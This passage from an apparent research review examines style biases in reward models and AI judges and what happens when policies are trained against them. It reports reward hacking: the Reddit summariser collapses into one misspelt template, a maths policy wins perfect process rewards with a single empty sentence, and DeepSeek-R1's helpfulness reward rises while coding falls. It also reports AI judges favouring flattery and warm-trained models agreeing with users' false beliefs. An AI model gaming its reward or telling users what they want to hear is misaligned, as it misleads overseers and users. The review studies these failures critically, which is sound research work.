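Zhang and colleagues estimated α, the weight on typical text in their formula, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They measured how predictable each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model, then used the difference in predictability in a Bradley–Terry regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

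The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other answer in its pair got the higher rating about 59% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness to the regression, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

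Matching on correctness rules out the explanation that raters find predictable answers more helpful because they are more often right. But predictability is the only predictor in the matched pairs, so α absorbs the effect of anything else that makes an answer both more predictable and more helpful. Length may be one such factor, since a longer answer gives the base model more context for predicting each new token. Clear grammar and staying on topic are others, and raters who reward these real merits raise α without showing a bias towards the familiar. The answers also weren't rewritten to make them more or less typical, as they were in the tests of lists and jargon. The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that raters tend to choose predictable text, but weaker evidence that they choose it because it is predictable.

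Zhang and colleagues also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, using five base models to measure how predictable each answer was. The preferred answer was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so some of that difference could arise because the preferred answers were more accurate. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred answers.

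### Length bias can run in either direction

Length was the first style bias to attract much attention. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023), which found that longer answers tended to be preferred in preference datasets. Developers have since tried to remove the bias, and some appear to have reversed it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: an older one based on the DeBERTa language model, three from the Skywork family, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. For each problem in a set of school maths problems, they generated a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a version of the correct one padded to nearly 480. Padding doesn't change whether a solution is right, so a reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one just as often when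 the correct one is padded.

None of the five reward models consistently chose the correct solution regardless of length. DeBERTa was no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models instead chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. A padded correct solution is still better than a wrong one, even if a reader might reasonably dislike the padding in a solution to a simple sum.

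Simple correlations would not have shown this reversal. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, the scores of the Skywork model based on Llama still rose with length (rank correlation 0.27), although Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise padding. For DeBERTa the correlation was 0.61. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between length and the scores of the reward model it starts from. Longer answers in these collections may be better on average, so a positive correlation doesn't show whether the model would reward padding.

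### Confidence and formatting

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when stated plainly than when hedged. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because plainly stated wrong answers then often scored higher. An ideal reward model would score a direct answer slightly higher than a hedged one when the answer is right, and slightly lower when it is wrong.

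A smaller test suggests that not every reward model favours a confident tone. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared an earlier Skywork model with ArmoRM, an open reward model that combines 19 ratings. ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident answers and to formatted ones, while Skywork gave lower scores to both. But Nadaf used only two pairs of answers for each feature, and warns that firm claims would need far more.

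Two other results give more reason for caution about Nadaf's paired answers. Nadaf also added directions associated with various qualities to Skywork's activations and measured how the score changed. Adding "confidence" raised the score, although the paired answers had suggested a penalty for it. Adding "hedging", roughly the opposite, raised the score by nearly as much. On formatting, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models trained on the same version of the Skywork data as Nadaf's Skywork model, including one with the same base model. It found a strong preference for lists using 100 pairs, which is better evidence than Nadaf's two pairs.

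Even so, reward models do not all favour the same style. The reversal of length bias is stronger evidence of this than Nadaf's test, because Fein and colleagues found it in a larger controlled comparison. Predicting the style a policy will drift towards therefore requires auditing the reward model that will train it.

### Familiar model styles

Reward models can also respond to text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To measure this resemblance, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and computed how predictable each answer was to ten other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then subtracted, for each of the ten, the median predictability for the other nine. An answer that is highly predictable to all ten models scores near zero, while one that is unusually predictable to Qwen gets a high value for Qwen. Typicality, as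 Zhang and colleagues use the term, instead measures how predictable an answer is to a single base model.

This measure was mostly weakly correlated with reward. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, and a correlation of 0.1 explains about 1% of the variance in reward rankings. But every reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, which explain 4% to 16% of the variance. Some of these were positive and others negative.

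An effect of 1% is small, and the larger figures come from picking the strongest of ten. The analysis also doesn't hold content fixed, so text that resembles one language model's output may deserve a higher score if that model writes better answers than the others. Fein and colleagues suspect that the preferences come from training data with many answers by the same few model families, but they haven't tested this by changing the data.

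### Human raters

Some preferences in reward models come from people. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates whether human feedback causes chatbots to overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward first had the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. The assistant used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model. It also used "underscore", "reliance" and "firstly" far more often.

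Juzek and Ward then built 30 pairs of abstracts on the same topics and of nearly equal length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words the assistant favours, and the other contained few. Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so they recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. After they removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. The abstract with more of the assistant's words won 52.4% of the time.

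Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that accounts for repeated raters and pairs, but they tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is about one and a half standard errors above chance, which would not normally count as significant.

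The experiment also doesn't show that raters' liking for "nuanced" made the assistant use it about 80 times as often. It was the word whose use had grown most, yet in pairs where it appeared, the abstract with more of the assistant's words won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Raters may have noticed the word and disliked it, as Juzek and Ward suggest. The two versions of Llama also differ in their supervised fine-tuning, which could have changed the vocabulary on its own.

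Even if the preference for these words is real, Juzek and Ward leave open whether it comes from the task or from the raters' age or dialect. Raters skimming an unfamiliar abstract may treat certain words as a sign of quality. They also tend to be young, which could matter because most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed.

Preference datasets show larger imbalances in formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but Zhang and colleagues call the collection a hybrid, so the figures may not reflect human preferences alone.

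Reward models may amplify the patterns in such data. On the rewritten pairs, a reward model favoured the five features (an average correlation of +0.36 with its choices), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12). Some of this difference may come from the rewrites, which make a feature more obvious than it would be in ordinary answers.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters because the models are cheaper. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. When one answer in a pair flattered the user or agreed too eagerly, the judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges' choices also differed from people's on length and vagueness.

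A reward model that learns from an AI judge's choices can pick up preferences like these. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such a reward inherits the judge's "blind spots and linguistic biases". Their survey offers this as a way of understanding the problem and does not measure how much bias is passed on. Developers often use AI judges to decide whether a new model is better, which can hide the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so a model that has drifted towards a judge's favourite style could look improved to that judge.

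### Public voting

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses these votes to rank models, which gives developers a reason to produce whatever style the public likes. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, tried to separate style from substance in *Does style matter?* (August 2024).

The ranking already used a Bradley–Terry regression that gave each model a strength. LMSYS added the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. It measured each difference in proportion to the total, so that for lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ the quantity is

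$$\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the differences to compare their effects.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of their apparent appeal comes from answers with lists being longer. Controlling for all four features dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

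A follow-up in April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and tone to the style features, using a language model to classify tone. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone helped a little, at 0.029, and a neutral one hurt by about the same amount. The coefficient for emoji count was almost zero. By contrast, Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) for the finding that preferences for lists, emojis and similar markers are pervasive in preference models. Voters may like the cheerful tone that often comes with emojis more than the emojis themselves.

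In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena suggests that neutral answers may seem disengaged. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The best tone depends on the request, and a reward model that learned only the average preference would not account for this.

LMSYS acknowledges a weakness in these analyses. Nobody assigned lengths or tones at random, so a long answer may win because it includes a useful step-by-step explanation. The regression would then attribute the effect of the explanation to length. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this problem better by rewriting answers, although they used far fewer prompts and raters.

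Developers have nonetheless tuned models for such votes. In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised for human preference, in LMArena's ranking. According to The Decoder (2025), comparisons that LMArena later released showed that this version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The version fell in the ranking once LMArena controlled for style and tone. A second public ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for length, formatting and loading time.

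### From scores to training

A preference in a reward model's scores isn't enough to predict its effect on training. Many audits compare answers across prompts, whereas training depends on how the model scores different answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues had their five reward models score 64 answers to each prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged about 0.10 in absolute value, much weaker than DeBERTa's 0.61 across a whole benchmark. A small β could still amplify this weaker correlation.

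Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be. Shinoda and colleagues had each of their three reward models choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate Llama 3 model on each set of choices. INF was the most accurate reward model on both benchmarks, but the model trained on its choices scored 7.42 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general assistance, against 7.64 for the model trained with FsfairX. FsfairX had the large length gap on RewardBench. GPT-4o graded MT-Bench, so the higher score could partly reflect a preference for style.

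Fein and colleagues did not train policies against the five reward models they audited. They note that the starting policy, the algorithm and the sampling method may all affect whether a bias spreads. An audit can identify a style that training would favour, but finding out how far the style takes over and whether the model gets worse at anything requires running the training.

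## Training runs against a flawed reward: what the outputs became and what was lost

OpenAI documented an early case of one style taking over during training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF with a KL penalty to train language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens.

Training against the reward model worked well at ordinary settings. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The reward model favoured longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered people's preference for the trained policies by only about five percentage points.

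Stiennon and colleagues then trained a range of policies with weaker and weaker penalties, using an earlier version of the reward model. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation, but less as optimisation continued. Eventually the reward model's score and people's preferences moved in opposite directions.

### One template for every post

A Reddit user's landlord hadn't repaired a broken fridge. In a heavily optimised policy's summary, the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair despite a "reasonable compromise offer???". The delay is "negatively effecting" the lease "both financially and relationally thoght wise?". The summary ends with swearing and a plea for help.

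Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from this policy. All eight contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, a misspelling of "thought" and the word "dumbass", although the posts cover subjects as different as gymnastics, old scars and a roommate's rent. This is the same kind of mode collapse as in the wedding story, but with published samples.

Stiennon and colleagues say that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts, but some seem less accurate than that. Where the human summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive on social networks, the policy's summary has her "obsessively snooping through personal stuff". Another human summary describes a person who lost a job and can't find the motivation to look for another, while the policy's version describes a "kid" who is putting off the search for medical reasons. The published table shows the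 human summaries but not the original posts, so the human writers may have left out some of these details.

At least one part of the template matches a measured bias. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually want advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a good summary raised its score from the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model about two-thirds of the time. The collapsed policy trained against an earlier reward model of the same size, so the match isn't exact. No similar test explains the misspellings or the swearing.

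The collapse also required extreme optimisation. The policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was about 250, so a typical summary from the policy was roughly $10^{108}$ times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. The policy that wrote only lists in the earlier example had a divergence of about 2.3. A stronger KL penalty would have prevented the misspelt template but could still have allowed a collapse into lists.

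### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in quality more precisely. Collecting human judgements throughout every run would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which represented real quality.

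They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score $R$ closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

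The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two formulas. The score starts at zero, rises while the $a$ term dominates, and then falls as the subtracted term grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. At twice the peak's divergence, the policy still has about 92% of its best gain, so a developer who trains somewhat too long may see only a small drop in average quality.

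Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the gold score declined. A larger policy began to decline at almost the same KL divergence from its starting point as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but its quality at any given distance was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

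The same pattern can occur without a reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO, show a similar rise and fall.

These curves are strong evidence of overoptimisation but only indirect evidence about style. Gao and colleagues did not measure variety, and their design would hide some kinds of collapse. The gold model learned from human choices, so if people like lists, it probably scores lists higher too. A policy that wrote nothing but lists could then keep raising its gold score. The gold score falls only when the policy exploits something that the proxy rewards and the gold model doesn't.

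Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors were independent of quality and either bounded or bell-shaped, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. The gold score fell, so the errors must either have had a heavier tail or have depended on the text itself. A preference for a particular style would make the errors depend on the text, but so would many other faults.

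### Process rewards and the rephrasing test

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with these scores as the only reward improves reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition.

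In training against a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4% of problems.

To find out what was earning the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had the policy solve problems from the 2025 competition, which it had not trained on. They then changed the wording and sentence structure of its solutions, kept the mathematical content, and scored them again. The scores should have stayed the same if training had improved the reasoning, and dropped if it had taught the policy phrases that the reward model favoured.

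| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| After training, original wording | 0.641 |

Training had added 0.395. After the rephrasing, 0.226 of that gain remained, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to content. They attribute the 0.169 that disappeared, 43% of the gain, to style.

That percentage is uncertain because the paper reports no scores for rephrased versions of the solutions from before training. Without them, we can't tell how much rephrasing lowers the score of any solution. In a separate test on a larger Skywork model, rephrasing lowered scores by 0.02 on average. If the effect was the same here, style would account for about 38% of the gain.

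The split could also understate the effect of style, because the test counts whatever survives rephrasing as "content", whether or not it makes the maths better. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained policy's reasoning as elaborate but flawed. Extra steps or a more impressive structure would survive rephrasing, and could raise a solution's score without making it more correct.

Tests before training had given little warning. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased, padded or shortened existing solutions, the scores from two process reward models with 7 billion parameters usually changed by less than 0.1. Such tests measure the effect of a typical rewrite, but reinforcement learning tries thousands of variations and reinforces those that score well, so it can find exceptions that an average hides. The comparison is imperfect because the Skywork model used in training was smaller, with 1.5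 billion parameters.

### Collapse into one sentence

The process reward model from the Qwen family led to a different failure. This reward model identifies the first wrong step, and a solution's total score is its lowest step score. Within 100 updates, the reward had reached 1.0 and accuracy had dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

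That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error and even its worst step gets a perfect score. The mode collapse was almost total, but the flaw in the reward had little to do with style. The policy exploited a scoring rule that penalised mistakes and gave no credit for progress.

We can learn little about lost ability from either run, because the policy could solve so few AIME problems before training. A test on easier maths, where the original model did well, would have shown whether training damaged its reasoning or merely failed to improve it. The Skywork run is clearer evidence that a reward can rise through changes in style without a matching gain in accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues do not report how varied the solutions were in that run, so it isn't evidence of collapse.

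### DeepSeek-R1 and the drop in programming performance

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model of that name. DeepSeek used verifiable rewards for maths, code and logic, and added a helpfulness reward model for general requests. An appendix plots a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems, declined.

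DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, and says that if a reward model has systematic biases or inaccuracies, the policy may learn answers that score well but differ from what people want. It doesn't identify the biases, show any of the answers or report how varied they were. The result supports the claim that optimising a flawed reward can reduce capability, but doesn't show that a preference for one style was responsible.

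Length is a less likely explanation than usual, because DeepSeek made sure that the preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's training data had similar lengths overall. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged those 66,000 pairs of answers. It may have had other preferences about style, as the judges in the audits did, and the reward model could have learned those. The reward model could also have learned to overrate wrong answers. We also can't rule out that training on general requests would have made the model worse at programming even with a better reward, because there was no second run on the same requests to test this.

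For helpfulness, the reward model scored only the final summary that the user sees, because DeepSeek wanted to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. If the plotted run used this design, programming performance fell even though the helpfulness score never judged the reasoning directly. This could happen because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the summary, whether the model is solving a programming problem or answering a prompt scored for helpfulness.

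DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

### Image generators that converge on one look

The effect of reward training on variety is clearer in image generators. Developers also train these with a reward model that has learned from people's choices between pictures. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe generators that converge on a single style or on widespread overexposure as their reward scores rise. They call this preference mode collapse.

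Chen and colleagues mainly used the reward model HPS-v2.1, which tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy images. In one example, it gave a high score to an oily, heavily rendered picture although the prompt was for a minimalist image. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy image, the image's score fell.

To measure collapse, they built a benchmark called DivGenBench with 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

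- **Faces.** The prompts ask for portraits of people with different ages, ethnicities, genders and features. Face-recognition software converts each face into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between vectors, so a lower score means more varied faces.
- **Artistic style.** The prompts name 27 styles, such as Rococo. For each generated image, software finds the most similar work in a collection of real art. The score estimates how much of the collection the images would match, relative to the result for a set of real artworks.
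- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five of some object. The score measures how much the positions of the objects differ between several images for the same prompt.
- **Tone.** The prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up how widely the images vary on each of the three.

Most of these prompts explicitly ask for something different each time. A generator with a narrow default look could still score well by following instructions, so a low score is evidence of lost steerability as well as a narrower default.

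Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev, an open image generator, with three existing reinforcement learning methods. They measured accuracy with GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, such as the right number of objects. They then repeated the runs with a reward that combined HPS-v2.1 with CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its prompt.

| Training | HPS-v2.1 reward | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
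|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1 Dev) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| DanceGRPO with CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
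| SRPO with CLIP | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 | 0.659 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety. Its style score fell by about three-quarters and its tone score by more than half. The GenEval score fell by about a fifth with both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. Both methods produced almost identical faces for different portrait prompts and kept their usual look when the prompt asked for a black-and-white picture.

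SRPO mostly avoided collapse, and its style score rose. But its HPS-v2.1 reward ended below that of the untrained generator, and it ran for 20 steps while the other two ran for 300. It may have avoided collapse because it optimized this reward only weakly.

The runs with CLIP are better evidence about the cause, because the reward changed while the generator and training method stayed the same. Compared with training on HPS-v2.1 alone, adding CLIP improved every measure of variety for Flow-GRPO and every measure except style for DanceGRPO, and it improved GenEval for both. The choice of reward therefore affected how far the generator collapsed with these two methods. The improvement could have come from CLIP rewarding images that match the prompt, or from weaker pressure to raise the HPS-v2.1 score, which rose less in their runs with CLIP. For SRPO, which had mostly escaped collapse, adding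 CLIP reduced variety in faces, style and layout.

People noticed the collapse too. Chen and colleagues asked 20 people to pick which of five models best showed the variety requested in a set of prompts. For tone, they chose the untrained generator 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. The fifth model was the team's own remedy, so the team had some incentive to find a serious problem with the others. The benchmark results also have no error bars, though the differences for Flow-GRPO are still too large to dismiss easily.

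*DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports similar results from methods of this kind: the images showed nearly identical characters from much the same angle. It attributes this to scoring each image separately, and concludes that only the kind of image with the highest average reward survives. This agrees with the theory of training without a KL penalty, but a strong enough penalty would preserve some of the other kinds.

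*Position* (2025), a critique of training for aesthetic appeal, reports that generators produced conventionally beautiful pictures even when prompts asked for unattractive or strange ones. Reward models gave low scores to images that faithfully followed such prompts, and they scored historically important artworks far below AI-generated images. These findings suggest that the reward models and the generators both favour conventional beauty, but they don't by themselves show that the reward caused the generators' behaviour.

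### Developers on the "AI look"

Companies that build image generators acknowledge the problem, but their explanations go beyond reward models. In BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, Black Forest Labs (BFL), the company behind FLUX, introduces a version of the model that is meant to avoid the "AI look". BFL describes oversaturated textures as a known issue in image generation but doesn't say what causes them.

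Krea, the company that worked with BFL on that model, describes its next one in *Krea 2 Technical Report*. Lee, Millon and colleagues write there that many systems have "converged toward a narrow set of default aesthetics" as developers concentrated on reliability. They identify two sources of bias in the data a generator learns from before any reward training. Developers often filter images by automatic aesthetic score, which can remove deliberately blurred images as poor quality. Some also include AI-generated images, and Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of these biases a model's output.

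Like a biased reward model, the filters use learned scores that favour certain looks, but they act by removing examples. A generator could therefore acquire the AI look without any reinforcement learning. This fits the style score of FLUX.1 Dev, which was only 0.179 before Chen and colleagues began their training, on a scale where a set of real artworks would score 1. Krea 2's training includes preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so its developers evidently think these methods are compatible with a wide range of styles.

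Averaging people's tastes may also contribute. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of second-hand notes on how Krea trained the earlier model, attributes the AI look to mixing different aesthetic preferences, which produces a bland compromise with simple symmetrical compositions and soft textures. A reward model trained on ratings from a large group could produce the same compromise even if it captured their average preference perfectly. The notes recommend choosing one clear artistic direction, which might make the pictures more distinctive but not more varied.

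### Collapse, lost capability or both

The runs support different parts of the claim:

| Training run | Collapse | Capability | Evidence that style was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Yes, into one template | Quality fell, and some summaries seem to have lost their meaning | Partial: the plea for help matches a measured bias |
| Gold and proxy rewards, Gao and colleagues | Not measured | Quality rose, then fell | None |
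| Skywork process reward, Tiwari and colleagues | Not measured | Accuracy stayed near zero | Good for part of the gain in reward |
| Qwen process reward, Tiwari and colleagues | Yes, into one sentence | Accuracy fell to zero from a very low level | Little: the reward favoured answers without errors |
| Helpfulness reward, *DeepSeek-R1* | Not reported | Programming performance fell | None |
| Image preference reward, Chen and colleagues | Yes, in faces, style, layout and tone | Steerability and GenEval scores fell | Fairly good: the reward favoured glossy images, and changing it reduced the collapse |

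The image runs come closest to showing that a biased reward leads to collapse and that collapse reduces capability. But HPS-v2.1 may have had faults other than its preference for glossy images, and any of them could have lowered the GenEval scores. Separating these effects would take two runs whose rewards differ only in how they score style.

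## Controlled experiments that train one style or viewpoint on purpose

Researchers can test whether a style itself reduces capability by choosing the style and keeping the rest of the training the same. They rewrite the example answers in that style, or add a simple rule to the reward, and compare the resulting model with one trained without the change. If the two models differ in accuracy or steerability, the style is the likely cause. This design tests the third link of the chain separately. It can't show which styles real reward models favour, and it usually shows little about amplification, because the experimenters make the style dominant on purpose.

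### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer: Mistral-Small, a Qwen model, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They started from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of ChatGPT's 3,667 answers to sound more empathetic, informal and validating without changing the meaning or the facts, then trained each model on the rewritten answers with SFT. They used no reward model, so their result is about the effect of a style, regardless of how a model acquires it.

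The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual accuracy. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so errors became about 60% more common on average.

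The gap also depended on what else the user wrote. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the difference was only 5.2 points. The gap also widened, to 11 points, when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

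The problem mostly did not show up on standard tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The larger models therefore seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

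To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would do the same harm as warm training, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers than the originals, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. The harm in this experiment came from training the warm style rather than from fine-tuning itself.

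The control has some gaps. The smaller Llama and Mistral-Small had no cold versions. Cold training made GPT-4o unstable, so the team used a lower learning rate than for warm training. They also compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the original answers. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while rewriting them, the models could have learned to soften corrections from the content of the examples as well as from their tone.

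### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. They trained Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models on three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same public source. One version kept ChatGPT's original answers, another made every answer warm, and an "adaptive" version varied the tone with the subject.

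Accuracy fell about as much after training on the original answers (6.3 points) as after training on the warm ones (5.9 points), averaged over the three models and the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. If Shi and colleagues had compared the warm models only with the untrained ones, they would have wrongly attributed the loss to warmth.

This seems to contradict the cold control, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. The cold control covered only the larger models, while two of the three models in the reply have just 8 billion parameters. The original answers also came from an early version of ChatGPT, so a newer model may get worse simply by imitating them. The reply tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the harm in open conversation and little of it on MMLU. The reply is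 therefore a good explanation of why small models do worse on standard tests after this kind of training, but a weaker one of why large models agree with sad users about false beliefs.

The reply also contains some evidence against warmth. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. After training on warm answers to these prompts, scores for maths and misconceptions fell by at most four points. But scores on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise expresses, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points for the three models. After training on adaptive answers, MASK scores fell by 8 and 6 points for two models and rose by 20 for the third. The adaptive answers to flattering or leading prompts were deliberately firm, so the comparison doesn't isolate tone. Still, the adaptive models scored higher than the warm ones on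 MASK in all six comparisons across the two training sets, though one difference was too small to mean much.

Asking for warmth in a prompt has less predictable effects. As the prompts grew warmer, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. Llama's rose from 39.0% to 64.6% with the warm instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues used, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to reason. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports similar variation among 13 open models with agreeable personas. Some became much more likely to agree with the user, while others didn't change or became less likely to.

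### Rewards for reasoning in one language

Reasoning models often switch languages while working on a problem, which makes their reasoning hard to read. Developers can discourage this with a reward for staying in the language of the question. The same solution can be written in German or English, so language counts as style here. This reward is also simple, so it has few hidden biases, unlike a learned reward model.

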